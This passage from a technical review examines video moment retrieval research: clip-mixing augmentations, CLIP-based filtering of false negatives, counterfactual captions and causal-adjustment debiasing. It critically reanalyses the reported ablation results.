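*Augmenting Moment Retrieval* (Wei, Tang and Yang, 2025) replaces all the original surroundings. Its method, AMR, drops clips at random from the target moment, then inserts the rest into a second video in place of a randomly chosen stretch of the same length. The workout might then start 20 seconds into a cooking video.

AMR can also insert distractors. To find them, it splits the training set in half, trains a model on one half, and collects the model's confident predictions on the other half that don't overlap the correct answer at all. It then swaps the halves and repeats the process. For the gym query, a distractor might be ten seconds of the woman standing around after exercising. Adding that footage to the spliced video provides the most useful comparison for training, because it shows the same woman in the same room without the workout.

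The benefit of splicing depends heavily on the training schedule. Wei and colleagues compared ordinary training with a two-stage version, in which the model trains for 40 epochs on spliced videos only, then for 100 epochs on real ones. The table gives average mAP on the QVHighlights validation split.

| Training videos | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 44.82 | 44.66 |
| With splicing | 42.56 | 47.11 |
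| With splicing and distractors | 43.88 | 48.07 |

In one-stage training, splicing lowers the score by more than two points. Wei and colleagues blame the abrupt cuts at the edges of the inserted target, which a model can learn to detect instead of the event. In two-stage training, splicing raises the score by about 2.5 points compared with two rounds of training on real videos, so the longer training doesn't explain the gain.

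The improvement is larger at the stricter threshold, with R1@0.7 rising from 48.84 to 54.00 and R1@0.5 from 64.58 to 67.68. Much of the gain therefore comes from better boundaries, which fits the method's stated aim. These scores come from ordinary videos, so they do not directly measure how much the model still relies on surrounding clips.

Adding two more losses raises average mAP to 51.66. The first, a distillation loss, keeps the model's original prediction slots close to what they learned in the first stage while a second set of slots adapts to real videos. The other pushes the query's similarity to the target above its similarity to the distractors.

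Random insert, the version that Park and colleagues tried, also lowered overall performance slightly. A target inserted into a single host video is the only footage from a different source, so a model may be able to find it without reading the query. BackgroundMix replaces each surrounding piece separately, so the target sits among a mix of footage from other videos and stands out less. That could explain why BackgroundMix helps in ordinary training and insertion doesn't, though nobody has tested the explanation directly. The target can still stand out when ForegroundMix has cut it into several pieces, because those pieces are usually the only footage that recurs.

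### Moving the target in time

All of these methods except BackgroundMix also change when the target occurs or how long it lasts. Simpler augmentations make these changes deliberately, to stop a model from guessing positions, without altering the footage itself.

Truncation is the easiest method. Removing the first 40 seconds of the gym video puts the workout at 20 to 50 seconds out of 110, so its centre moves from 0.50 to 0.32 and its width grows from 0.20 to 0.27. Removing the last 50 seconds instead moves the centre to 0.75. The query stays the same, so a model that always answers it with the same start and end, as fractions of the video's length, gets most of these versions wrong. Stretching or shortening the footage before and after the target has a similar effect.

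Another method is to pair a video with an unrelated query and train the model to give every clip a low relevance score. A model that gets its answer from the query alone can't detect that the event is missing from the video. TD-DETR adopts this method from QD-DETR, so it doesn't explain why TD-DETR outperforms QD-DETR.

These methods do little to reduce a model's reliance on scenery. After truncation, the video still shows the woman walking into the red gym ten seconds before the workout and leaving ten seconds after it, so a model can detect the gym as easily as before. When the query is an unrelated one about a chef, the model can reject the whole video just because it shows no kitchen.

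Content mixing can therefore improve a model by changing the footage around the target or by changing the target's position, and TD-DETR does both at once. If the partner's clips always came last, an $\alpha$ of 0.7 would move the centre of the gym workout from 0.50 to about 0.36 on average.

Comparing partner videos helps separate the two effects. QVHighlights videos are about equally long, so the choice of partner hardly affects where the target ends up. Differences in results between similar, random and dissimilar partners must therefore come from the content of the added clips. Similar partners beat dissimilar ones by 3.1 points of average mAP, a reasonable lower estimate of how much the content matters.

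The other 4.8 points of the gain over QD-DETR appear even with dissimilar partners. Some of that comes from the difference tokens, which added 2.1 points by themselves in the preprint. That leaves very roughly 2.7 points for the combined effect of the new position and the presence of footage from another video. The remainder is only about 1.4 points with the preprint's own run of the baseline, which scored 42.54 instead of 41.22. On R1@0.7, dissimilar partners bring almost no gain, so the new position can account for even less.

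MomentMix gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of changing the surroundings, because BackgroundMix changes them without moving the target. BackgroundMix adds 1.4 points of average mAP on top of ForegroundMix. The 2.3 points from ForegroundMix reflect more than the target's position, because shuffling also breaks up the sequence in which the woman walks in, exercises and stands around. This weakens the link between the target and its surroundings without any footage from elsewhere. Random crop and random insert also change the target's timing or length, and neither raised the overall score. New positions alone are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain from mixing on QVHighlights.

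Ordinary test scores are also a poor measure of whether a model has stopped guessing positions, because a method that stops the guessing could lower them. The reversed test sets of Kong and colleagues measure this better.

A direct comparison would train the same model on three versions of each video. The first would replace the surrounding clips but leave the target at its original time. The second would move the target by rearranging clips from the same video, and the third would keep that new position but surround the target with clips from a different video. The difference between the last two would measure the effect of using clips from another video when the target's position is fixed. All three versions need only the stored vectors and could use the same number of clips, so the experiment would take little more compute than three ordinary training runs.

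## Choosing replacement clips by their relevance to the query

Content mixing labels every clip it adds as not matching the query, without checking whether that is true. The annotators of QVHighlights marked all the matching clips in a query's own video but never compared the query with clips from other videos. Suppose mixing surrounds the target moment for the QVHighlights query "Woman fries cauliflower in a saute pan" with clips from another cooking video, and one of these shows a different woman frying cauliflower. That clip is a *false negative*, and training treats matching it to the query as an error.

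A false negative can teach the model the kind of shortcut that mixing should discourage. Suppose the model rightly gives both frying clips a score of 0.8. The penalty from the saliency loss is then 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.2, and training pushes the two scores apart until they differ by 0.2. Both clips show frying, so the model has to separate them by something else, such as the tiles in the first kitchen or the footage next to each clip.

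Some queries are much more likely than others to produce false negatives. Few other videos will show a blonde woman working out under red lights, but many travel vlogs probably contain a clip that fits another QVHighlights query, "Women are riding on a train together". TD-DETR should also produce more false negatives than random pairing would, because it picks the most similar video in the batch and can insert even that video's target moment. Moon and colleagues show examples of false negatives in their CVA paper but don't count how often they occur.

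### The accepted band

CVA tries to filter these clips out before mixing. Its augmentation starts with a mask $M$, which has the value 1 for each clip to keep and 0 for each clip to replace. For a video $V_A$ and a randomly chosen partner $V_B$, the mixed video is

$$V_{\text{mix}} = M \odot V_A + (1 - M) \odot V_B$$

The method fills each gap with a random clip from the part of $V_B$ that passes the filter, although the formula, read literally, would put each clip of $V_B$ at its original position. The mixed video is as long as the original and the target stays where it was, so unlike TD-DETR's mixing, this augmentation can't improve a model by varying the target's position.

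The filter relies on CLIP. Before training, the method computes the cosine similarity between every clip $i$ and every query $j$ in the dataset:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{f_i^{\,v} \cdot f_j^{\,t}}{\lVert f_i^{\,v} \rVert \, \lVert f_j^{\,t} \rVert}$$

Here $f_i^{\,v}$ is CLIP's vector for the clip and $f_j^{\,t}$ its vector for the query. The method then sorts these similarities into two sets. $S_{\text{gt}}$ contains the matching pairs, in which the clip comes from the query's own target moment, and $S_{\text{non}}$ contains all other pairs. Each set supplies one limit:

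$$\theta_{\min} = \text{Percentile}_{10}(S_{\text{non}}), \qquad \theta_{\max} = \text{Percentile}_{60}(S_{\text{gt}})$$

A clip can replace another only if its similarity to the current query falls between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit excludes clips so unrelated to the query that the model would learn little from rejecting them. The upper limit excludes clips that are likely to match the query.

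Both limits are loose. By definition, only 10% of non-matching pairs fall below the lower limit. If matching pairs generally have higher similarities than non-matching pairs, fewer than 40% of non-matching pairs, and probably far fewer, lie above the upper limit. The filter therefore accepts between 50% and 90% of the clips in a typical partner video.

It also accepts many false negatives, since 60% of the genuine matches lie below the upper limit. If the clip of the second woman frying cauliflower has a similarity typical of a labelled match, it has about a 60% chance of being accepted. The real chance may be higher, because annotators wrote each query about the footage in front of them, and a match from another video will often lack some of the details and have a lower similarity. Moon and colleagues say their strategy ensures that only unrelated clips enter the mix, but these thresholds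 can't guarantee that.

### A mixed version of the gym video

In the gym video, the workout fills 15 of the 75 clips. CVA protects these and one more clip on each side, 17 in all, which leaves 58 that it could replace. It replaces 30% of those, or about 17, and keeps the other 41.

The woman is also in the gym for five clips before the workout and five after it. Two of these ten are protected neighbours. If the method picks the clips to replace at random, each of the other eight stays with a probability of 70%, so the expected number that remain is

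$$2 + 0.7 \times 8 = 7.6$$

So nearly every mixed video still shows the woman in the gym before the workout and standing around after it, and a model that uses this sequence to infer when the workout happens can keep doing so. MomentMix replaces all the surrounding footage, which disrupts the sequence much more.

Moon and colleagues argue that replacing too many clips disrupts the video's temporal structure, but their results don't show at what proportion this begins. Without protected neighbours, R1@0.7 on the QVHighlights validation split was 50.54 when they replaced 20% of the surrounding clips, 50.92 at 30% and 51.23 at 40%, the highest proportion they report. They chose 30%, which had the best R1@0.5.

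Protecting one neighbouring clip on each side of the target raised R1@0.7 from 50.92 to 51.98. Protecting two on each side gave 51.43, and three gave 51.20. One point is only about 16 queries, so the number of protected neighbours may not matter much. Some benefit is plausible, because the clips just outside the target help a model locate the target's boundaries.

### Comparing two versions of the same video

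CVA's other main addition is a contrastive loss that uses two mixed versions of each video. The workout is identical in both, so the model should represent it in the same way whatever surrounds it. The loss enforces this only at the first and last clips of the target, which serve as anchors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CBD}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \log \frac{\exp\bigl(s(z_b, z_b^+)/\tau\bigr)}{\exp\bigl(s(z_b, z_b^+)/\tau\bigr) + \sum_{n}\exp\bigl(s(z_b, z_n)/\tau\bigr)}$$

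$B$ contains the two boundary positions, clips 31 and 45 in the gym video. $z_b$ is the model's vector for an anchor in the first version, and $z_b^+$ is its vector for the same clip in the second. The vectors $z_n$ belong to negatives from the first version, $s$ is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ is a temperature. All the vectors come from layers that have already combined the clips with the query.

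Some of the negatives are the clips within two positions of the target, which in the gym video are clips 29, 30, 46 and 47. For each boundary, the method adds the five other clips outside the target whose vectors most resemble the anchor's. These are probably the remaining clips of the woman standing around in the gym. Recognising the room doesn't separate them from the workout, so the loss stays high until the model learns another difference, as in the comparison of two clips of the same drummer.

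The target differs from the negatives in position as well as in exercise. It has the same position in both versions, while every negative has a different one, so a model whose vectors encode position could lower the loss without recognising exercise. Moving the target in one of the two versions would prevent this.

The look-alike clips account for nearly all the benefit. With only the neighbouring clips as negatives, R1@0.7 was 51.94, no better than without the loss. It rose to 54.89 with two look-alikes for each boundary and stayed about the same with five (54.84) or seven (54.97), then fell to 52.71 with ten.

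When Moon and colleagues used every clip of the target as anchors, R1@0.7 fell from 52.63 to 48.12. They suggest that this suppresses the natural variation within a moment. Taking anchors from the middle of the target barely changed the score, which was 52.36.

They also measured boundary accuracy more directly. For predictions that already had an IoU of at least 0.7, they compared the first two seconds of the predicted and annotated moments, then the last two, and averaged the two overlaps. If the workout starts at 60 seconds and a model predicts 61, the two opening segments share one second out of three, an IoU of 0.33. Adding the loss raised the average from 50.0% to 54.3%. The model therefore places boundaries more precisely, though it could do this either by detecting cuts or by recognising actions.

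### What each part adds

The complete model also has a new encoder, which processes the clips before they are combined with the words of the query. Its three blocks let clips exchange information within windows of 5, 15 and 75 clips (10 seconds, 30 seconds and the whole video). A set of 100 learned vectors collects information from the clips and passes it back to them. The encoder gives the surrounding clips more ways to influence the target's representation, which seems to work against the aim of making that representation independent of them.

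The table gives results on the QVHighlights validation split.

| Training | R1@0.5 | R1@0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.12 | 46.77 |
| Query-agnostic mixing | 63.08 | 48.39 |
| Query-aware mixing | 65.32 | 51.98 |
| Query-aware mixing and encoder | 67.62 | 52.63 |
| Query-aware mixing and boundary loss | 67.87 | 53.02 |
| Full model | 69.61 | 54.84 |

The encoder improves R1@0.5 by 2.3 points but R1@0.7 by only 0.65, and the gain in R1@0.7 depends on the window sizes. Six of the ten window-size combinations that Moon and colleagues tried gave a lower R1@0.7 than using no encoder.

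On their project page, Moon and colleagues credit the boundary loss with a gain of 2.86 points in R1@0.7. That is the full model's entire gain over query-aware mixing, so it includes the encoder's contribution. The loss adds 1.0 point without the encoder and 2.2 points with it.

Query-aware mixing brings the largest gain, 5.2 points over the baseline and 3.6 over query-agnostic mixing. The 3.6-point difference doesn't cleanly measure the value of taking the query into account, because the query-agnostic row uses the mixing strategy from TD-DETR, which differs from CVA's in how it picks the partner, where the added clips go and whether the target moves. CVA also protects a neighbour on each side, which has nothing to do with the query.

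The effect of protecting neighbours can be removed. In a separate test of the thresholds by Moon and colleagues, the best run matches the run that protected no neighbours on every metric, so the other runs in that test presumably protected none either. Without protected neighbours, CVA scores 50.92, which cuts its lead over query-agnostic mixing to 2.5 points. The lead falls to 1.4 points against the 49.48 that Zhou and colleagues report in their preprint for TD-DETR's mixing alone, from the same baseline. The filter itself probably adds between 1.4 and 2.5 points, unless other differences between the two methods hide or inflate its effect.

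The threshold runs themselves are a better test, because only the filter changes.

| Lower limit (percentile of non-matching pairs) | Upper limit (percentile of matching pairs) | R1@0.5 | R1@0.7 | Highlight detection mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 63.64 | 48.88 | 38.66 |
| 40 | 90 | 63.20 | 49.65 | 39.46 |
| 40 | 60 | 64.68 | 49.71 | 41.71 |
| 10 | 60 | 64.45 | 50.92 | 41.38 |

Lowering the upper limit from 90 to 60 should cut the number of false negatives that get through by about a third. If false negatives do much harm, this should help at any lower limit. R1@0.7 rises by 2.0 points when the lower limit is 10, but by only 0.06 when it is 40. R1@0.5 improves in both cases, and highlight detection improves by 2.7 and 2.3 points respectively. False negatives directly affect the saliency scores used for highlight detection, so its gains are the paper's best evidence that the upper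 limit works as intended. The benefit for precise boundaries is less certain. Moon and colleagues don't report results for an upper limit below 60, so we don't know whether removing more of the likely matches would help further.

### Hard or safe replacements

TD-DETR's results seem to conflict with CVA's. CVA gains from leaving out the clips most similar to the query, but when Zhou and colleagues compared partner videos for TD-DETR, similar ones gave the best scores.

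However, TD-DETR compares whole videos with each other and ignores the query, while CVA compares single clips with the query. A video about the same gym may contain no clip of anyone exercising. Under TD-DETR, it would be an excellent video to pair with the original, and CVA's filter might accept many of its clips.

TD-DETR also picks the most similar partner from only 31 random videos, so on average about 3% of all the training videos are more similar than the one it picks. Zhou and colleagues haven't shown that using the most similar video in the whole dataset would work even better. With such a partner, the harm from false negatives might outweigh the benefit of harder comparisons.

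So both results fit the idea that a moderately similar clip is best. It should share enough with the target that the room or the objects don't distinguish the two, but it shouldn't show the event itself. I expect most researchers would find this idea sensible, but CVA's experiments don't demonstrate it.

Moon and colleagues got their best results with a very wide band of relevance. Raising the lower limit to remove more of the easy clips improved R1@0.7 by 0.8 points when the upper limit was 90, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the upper limit was 60. They attribute the loss to reduced variety among the replacements. If harder clips were as valuable as TD-DETR's results suggest, raising the lower limit should have helped more.

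CVA's boundary loss suggests another way to reconcile the results. Its look-alike negatives are very hard, and they help a great deal. Most of them probably come from the original video, where annotators have already marked every clip that matches the query, so they are unlikely to be false negatives. Nobody has checked look-alikes from other videos. If this explanation is right, hard negatives are useful whenever their labels are reliable, and the upper limit is a crude substitute for checking the labels.

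Charades-STA queries describe a small set of everyday actions, so a clip of somebody opening a door in one video will often match a query from another. False negatives should therefore be common, and a method that removes them should have a large advantage. Moon and colleagues leave TD-DETR out of their comparison on this dataset, but Zhou and colleagues report an R1@0.7 of 40.35 for it with similar partners, and CVA scores 40.78. On the QVHighlights test split, CVA leads by about five points (55.32 against 50.37). The models differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive, and the same percentiles may not suit both datasets. Still, the small lead on Charades-STA counts against the claim that CVA's lead on QVHighlights comes mainly from avoiding false negatives.

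A direct experiment would test similar and random partners, each with and without the query filter, while keeping the number of replaced clips and the position of the target the same. If false negatives are the main problem with similar partners, the filter should improve results more for them than for random partners, and similar partners with the filter should give the best result of the four. It would also help to have a person count how many of a few hundred replacement clips from each version match the query.

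### What a CLIP filter removes

CLIP's similarity depends heavily on objects and places, so the filter is more reliable for queries that a still picture can answer, such as "A large buffet is on a table", than for queries where the action decides whether a clip matches. The table shows what would probably happen to four replacement clips for the query about frying cauliflower.

| Replacement clip | Matches the query? | Likely similarity | Probable result |
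|---|---|---|---|
| Another woman frying cauliflower, pan in full view | Yes | High | Removed, which avoids a false negative |
| A woman standing beside a pan of raw cauliflower | No | High | Removed, which loses a useful comparison |
| Another woman frying cauliflower, pan mostly hidden | Yes | Moderate | Kept as a false negative |
| A man parking a car | No | Low | Kept or removed, with little effect either way |

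The second row matters most for shortcuts. A model that matches the query only to cauliflower and a pan would wrongly accept this clip, so training on it as a negative would penalise the shortcut. Suppose four out of every hundred candidate clips show a woman with cauliflower in a pan, and she is frying it in only one of them. A filter that removes all four avoids wrongly labelling one clip as a negative, but it also discards three that the model could reject only by recognising the action. Cauliflower in a pan then never appears in the remaining clips, so it becomes an even better sign of the target.

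The grounding model's input makes this worse. Each clip's vector combines CLIP features, which the filter also uses, with motion features from SlowFast, and only the CLIP features come from a model trained to match pictures with text. The grounding model can't easily use the CLIP features to reject a clip whose CLIP similarity to the query is high. It would have to use the motion features instead, but the filter removes some of the examples that would train it to do so.

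The filter affects only the replacements, which limits the damage. In the gym video, 41 of the unprotected clips outside the target are still original, and the boundary loss selects those that look most like the workout. CVA probably learns more about actions from this original footage than from the replacements. Its low score when the target is masked with zeros can't confirm this, because masking hides the room along with the exercise.

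A filter could also compare queries with each other. Park and colleagues do this in MomentMix, taking replacements only from moments whose queries are unlike the current one. This comparison takes the verb into account directly, but it works only for footage that somebody has described. Alternatively, CLIP could make the first pass, and a video-language model could check only the clips above the upper limit. Clips with the right objects but the wrong action could then go back into the pool. This would make the replacements both harder and safer, provided the second model recognises actions better than CLIP does.

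## Counterfactual captions and causal adjustment

A *counterfactual example* is a copy of an example with only one factor changed. If the correct answer also changes, a model can get both versions right only by using that factor. Suppose "works out" in the gym query becomes "takes a nap". The woman, her hair, the gym and the red lighting still match the video, so only the action makes the new sentence false.

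Mixed videos only approximate this. TD-DETR's mixing also moves the target, and even CVA's mixing adds abrupt joins and alters what the attention layers pass into the target's clips. If a model improves after training on mixed videos, any of these changes could be the reason. It is much easier to change one thing at a time in a sentence than in a video.

### Six captions for one video

Ma and colleagues built Feint6K, a dataset that tests models with edited captions. Forty annotators worked on 6,243 videos from MSR-VTT and VATEX, two standard collections of captioned videos. For each video, they wrote five false captions that kept the people and objects of the true one but named a different action that was plausible in that setting. For a man with a football on a field, the captions might have him kick it, catch it or throw it. Reviewers sent poor edits back. The model must pick the true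 caption out of the six.

The table shows how often, as a percentage, each model's first choice was right. In ordinary retrieval, the false captions come from other videos in the test set.

| Model | MSR-VTT, ordinary | MSR-VTT, six edited | VATEX, ordinary | VATEX, six edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | under 0.1 | 16.7 | under 0.1 | 16.7 |
| CLIP | 26.3 | 37.3 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| InternVideo | 37.5 | 45.8 | 76.9 | 44.1 |
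| InternVideo, fine-tuned | 49.1 | 58.6 | 87.9 | 58.2 |
| The same, trained on edited captions | 48.9 | 65.8 | 87.3 | 65.6 |
| People | – | 95.2 | – | 96.8 |

Ma and colleagues stress the fall from 87.9 to 58.2 on VATEX, but the two numbers aren't on the same scale, because one comes from choosing among a whole test set and the other from choosing among six captions. On MSR-VTT the score goes up. The comparison with people is more informative, since the fine-tuned model trails them by 37 to 39 points on a task people find easy. Models also found the task much easier when Ma and colleagues gave them six ordinary captions, so the edits themselves cause the difficulty.

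Even CLIP, an image model, scores more than twice as high as guessing. A model must therefore be able to reject some of the false captions without following the action over time, for instance because a frame shows that nobody is climbing.

The text encoder may partly explain why InternVideo responds less strongly to wrong actions than to wrong objects. If an encoder gives "folds the paper" and "unfolds the paper" nearly the same vector, better video features can't separate them. Ma and colleagues measured how far the edits move the text vectors alone, and found that text encoders trained together with images or video behaved very differently from one built on a pure language model.

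Their remedy, LLM-teacher, adds edited captions to training. A parser finds the action word in each training caption, and a language model fills the gap with ten other actions. These captions share the true one's objects, so recognising the objects no longer satisfies the contrastive loss. Some replacements turn out to be true, though. If "jogs" replaces "runs", the edited caption is a false negative. A second version of the method therefore gives each caption $t$ a soft target:

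$$q_t = \frac{\exp\bigl(\text{sim}(e_p, e_t)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_u \exp\bigl(\text{sim}(e_p, e_u)/\tau\bigr)}$$

Here $e_p$ is a separate language model's vector for the true caption, $e_t$ is its vector for caption $t$, and the sum runs over the true caption and its ten edits. Training pushes the video-text model's probabilities towards these targets, so giving probability to a near-synonym adds little to the loss. The drawback is that such vectors may also place opposites like "opens" and "closes" near each other.

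With hard labels, InternVideo scored 64.2 and 63.8 on the two halves of Feint6K, but its ordinary retrieval score on VATEX fell by 2.7 points. With soft targets, it scored higher on Feint6K (the scores in the table) and fell by only 0.6 points on VATEX. Edits that changed an object instead of the action did not help. The best model still scores about 30 points below people.

### False captions from the model itself

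Captioning models also rely on static cues. They may report an action because the object that usually goes with it is in view. The survey *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this error context-driven fabrication and recommends counterfactual training to counter it.

*Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces SANTA, a method that gets its false captions from the model it is meant to correct. The model describes a training video without using the objects and actions in the true caption, their synonyms or any broader terms for them, so it gives its next-best guesses, which show what it tends to make up. For a video of someone mopping, it might write about a broom and sweeping. Training then pulls the video's features towards the true caption and away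 from the false one. It does the same for individual objects, which a tracker follows through the video, and for actions, which a small network represents by combining the tracks of the objects involved.

The base model was LLaVA-Video, a video-language model with seven billion parameters. Its F1 score, which combines how much of a caption is true with how much of the true content the caption covers, rose from 27.5 to 34.0 for actions and from 29.5 to 39.7 for objects. On a multiple-choice test that checks for made-up content, accuracy on actions rose from 83.1% to 85.8%.

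The false captions contributed little to the improvement on actions. With every other part of SANTA in place, they added 0.9 points of F1 for objects and 0.1 for actions, or 0.4 for actions when the score accepts synonyms. This is probably because SANTA bans the true objects as well as the true actions from the false captions. If a caption mentions sweeping with a broom and the video shows no broom, the model can reject the caption without checking the action. The edits in LLM-teacher keep the objects unchanged and helped far more with actions, although the two papers use different models and tests.

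### Adjusting for a confounder

Other researchers have tried to use causal inference to remove spurious correlations, mostly without editing any examples. A *confounder* is a common cause of two things, which makes them occur together even if neither affects the other. *Interventional Video Grounding with Dual Contrastive Learning* (Nan, Qiao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Charades-STA, whose training set has 208 examples relevant to "he starts holding a vacuum to clean up" and only 35 for "a person fixes a vacuum". A model may learn to connect "vacuum" with holding one, and then answer the repair query with the cleaning moment. Nan and colleagues blame selection bias, in which the way people put the dataset together influenced both the inputs and the answers.

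Let $X$ be the video and query, $Y$ the predicted interval and $z$ a value of the confounder. An ordinary model learns

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\, P(z \mid X)$$

Backdoor adjustment changes the last factor:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\, P(z)$$

The notation $do(X)$ means setting $X$ deliberately instead of observing it. Each value of $z$ is then weighted by its overall frequency, not its frequency alongside this input.

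As an invented example, suppose the confounder is the type of script the actors followed. Half of all scripts are about cleaning and half about repairs, but 95% of the queries that mention a vacuum come from cleaning scripts. For one such query, the moment where someone holds the vacuum has a probability of 0.9 under a cleaning script and 0.2 under a repair script. The ordinary model gives this moment a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.87. Adjustment lowers it to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which leaves more probability for a moment that shows a repair.

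Causal adjustment works only if researchers have measured the confounder and it accounts for all the common causes. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe theirs, so they substitute the dataset's vocabulary of people, actions and objects, weighting each phrase by its frequency. These phrases are odd stand-ins for a selection process. The repair query asks about the action "fix", so a model shouldn't average it away.

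The next step is a bigger problem. Running the model once for every phrase would be slow, so Nan and colleagues turn each phrase into a vector $z$, add it to the features $X$, and take the average before the prediction instead of after it. Because the frequencies add up to one, the average simplifies:

$$\sum_z (X + z)\, p(z) = X + \sum_z z\, p(z) = X + \bar{z}$$

The paper doesn't state this simplification explicitly. The vector $\bar{z}$ is the same for every video and every query, so the adjustment adds a constant, which a network layer's bias term can already do. A trained model can't use this constant to treat vacuum queries differently from others. The method therefore neither identifies the confounder nor reweights the data.

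Scores still improved. On Charades-STA, the full model's R1@0.7 was 32.88, compared with 30.80 without the adjustment. Without both the adjustment and the paper's contrastive losses, it was 24.12. But the scores for that version nearly match the published scores of the base model, which Nan and colleagues had reimplemented, so some of the larger gap may come from the new implementation. They also tested only on the standard splits, where the training set's patterns mostly hold, so the results can't show whether the model stopped relying on the correlation.

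Tang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Temporal Sentence Grounding via Causal Inference*, name a slightly different confounder, the annotators' preference for certain words and phrases. They build a similar dictionary but use attention to weight its entries by their similarity to the query, so this version can at least respond to the word "vacuum". However, the adjustment formula requires weights that don't depend on the input, and attention brings back something close to the $P(z \mid X)$ that the formula was meant to remove. The module may be a useful extra layer, but it doesn't perform backdoor adjustment as the formula defines it.

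The complete method raised R1@0.7 on the QVHighlights test split from 45.20 to 45.91. The score fell from 29.39 to 29.30 on Charades-CD, a version of Charades-STA whose test moments are distributed differently from its training moments. It rose from 29.50 to 31.94 on queries with words that never appear in training, and fell from 22.89 to 22.60 on queries that combine familiar words in new ways. If the method removed spurious correlations, the gains should be largest where those correlations break down, and only the test with new words fits that pattern.

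### Subtracting what the words alone predict

*Counterfactual Cross-modality Reasoning for Weakly Supervised Video Moment Localization* (Lv, Su and Wen, 2023) addresses a measurable shortcut. In weakly supervised localisation, the training data pair videos with queries but contain no timestamps. The model hides some of the query's words and predicts them from a candidate stretch of video. Training treats the stretch as a match if the words are easy to predict from it. But in "person stands in doorway holding a glass", the model may guess "glass" from "holding", whatever the stretch shows.

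Lv and colleagues add a branch that guesses the hidden words from the visible ones alone. For each possible word, let $\phi$ be the score based on video and text together and $\psi$ the score based on text alone. The model multiplies $\phi$ by $\sigma(\psi)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It then subtracts the result it would get if the first score were a constant $\mu$ for every word:

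$$\phi\,\sigma(\psi) - \mu\,\sigma(\psi) = (\phi - \mu)\,\sigma(\psi)$$

Suppose a stretch of video shows a book and no glass, so $\phi$ is 1.0 for "glass" and 1.2 for "book". The text branch scores "glass" much higher, with $\sigma(\psi)$ at 0.9 against 0.5 for "book". Before the subtraction, "glass" ranks first, with 0.9 against 0.6. With $\mu$ at 1, the scores become 0 for "glass" and 0.1 for "book", so "book" ranks first.

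The method assumes that the bias comes from a direct path from the visible words to the hidden ones, not from a confounder, and its text branch estimates the strength of that path for every query. The method is therefore better justified than one that uses a dictionary as a proxy for an unobserved confounder. The correction is incomplete because $\sigma(\psi)$ remains in the formula as a multiplier. Tang and colleagues use the same formula to subtract the prediction made from the video alone, so the video-only score also remains in their predictions.

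The gains are modest. On Charades-STA, R1@0.7 rose from 22.36 to 23.75. On ActivityNet Captions, R1@0.5 rose from 28.19 in Lv and colleagues' own run of the base model to 30.39, which is still below that model's published score of 31.37.

### Inventing false clues about position

*Bias-Conflict Sample Synthesis and Adversarial Removal Debias Strategy for Temporal Sentence Grounding* (Qi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents BSSARD, a method that addresses links between a single input, either the words or the video, and the position of the target moment. In ActivityNet Captions, for example, moments described with "see" tend to fall in the first half of the video. Qi and colleagues use a second network to generate new links of this kind instead of trying to list the existing ones themselves.

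At each training step, the method draws a random false interval. A generator network turns it into a vector and adds this to the features of the video or the query. The generator learns to make the grounding model answer with the false interval, while the grounding model learns to give the true one and to detect the alteration. Because the false intervals can fall anywhere, relying on position cues no longer helps the grounding model.

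Qi and colleagues tested the method on data where the assumed regularity doesn't hold, and it clearly helped. On the Charades-CD test set with shifted moments, R1@0.7 rose from 22.52 to 27.17 for their strongest base model. The gain on the matching version of ActivityNet Captions was smaller, from 13.51 to 14.93. Scores also improved on test moments distributed as in training.

Qi and colleagues also shuffled the words of each query, and R1@0.5 fell from 47.2 to 15.1 with BSSARD and from 43.1 to 18.3 without it. They interpret the larger drop with BSSARD as a sign of less bias. But a shuffled query still contains words like "see" or "cook", so a model that guesses positions from single words could still make the same guesses. The drops mainly show that both models depend on word order.

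BSSARD trains against false clues in general, so it doesn't need to identify a confounder. But all of these clues concern position, and the generator's vectors don't have to resemble anything in a real video. In the gym example, the red walls still predict the workout as well as before. The other three methods don't change that either, because none of them represents the scene as a possible source of the error.

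### Choosing a caption without the video

Edited captions have their own weakness, since a model may recognise the edit. Ma and colleagues report that annotators who ran out of ideas fell back on common actions, so "jump", "climb" and "laugh" appear unusually often in the false captions. Other edits describe rare events, such as kicking a snowman or dropping a watermelon. A language model could rule some of these out without the video.

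The overused verbs alone can't explain much of the models' accuracy. If every set of six had one caption with such a verb and a model always rejected it, guessing among the rest would succeed 20% of the time instead of 16.7%. With two such captions, it would succeed 25% of the time, still far below InternVideo's 58%. Wording clues also make the test easier, so without them the models would probably be even further behind people.

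The gain from LLM-teacher is more open to doubt. It trains the model on ten machine-edited captions per video, nearly all of them wrong. The text encoder could lower the loss by learning to recognize the wording of edited captions and placing them far from every video. People wrote the captions in Feint6K, so this shortcut would carry over only in part, but some of the seven points could come from it. One test would be to pair each set of captions with an unrelated video. Any score above 16.7%, the score for guessing, would then have to come from the wording. Ma and colleagues report the score for guessing but none for a model that sees only the captions.

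Answer options can also help a model know what to look for. *FADE* (2026) tested models on counterfactual videos in three formats. GPT-5.6 scored 84.0 with multiple-choice questions, 40.4 when answering in its own words, and 25.8 when describing the video unprompted. Open questions are harder for anyone, so the drop doesn't measure how often a model could choose correctly without watching.

A cleaner control keeps the text and changes the video. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) take a clip of a rice cooker opening and play it backwards, so that the cooker closes. The question and the options stay the same, but the correct answer flips. Both versions contain the same frames, so no static cue can separate them. A model that ignores the video gives the same answer twice and never gets both right. Other edits mirror the clip, change its speed or stop it before the action is complete.

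Kim and colleagues also remove clues that the question generator might introduce. They balance the data so that each scene appears equally often with each answer, the length of an option doesn't give the answer away, and a text-only language model is no more likely to choose the correct option than the others. On their own tests with new clips, replacing the video with its middle frame, repeated, lowered accuracy to about 38%, compared with 33% for guessing.

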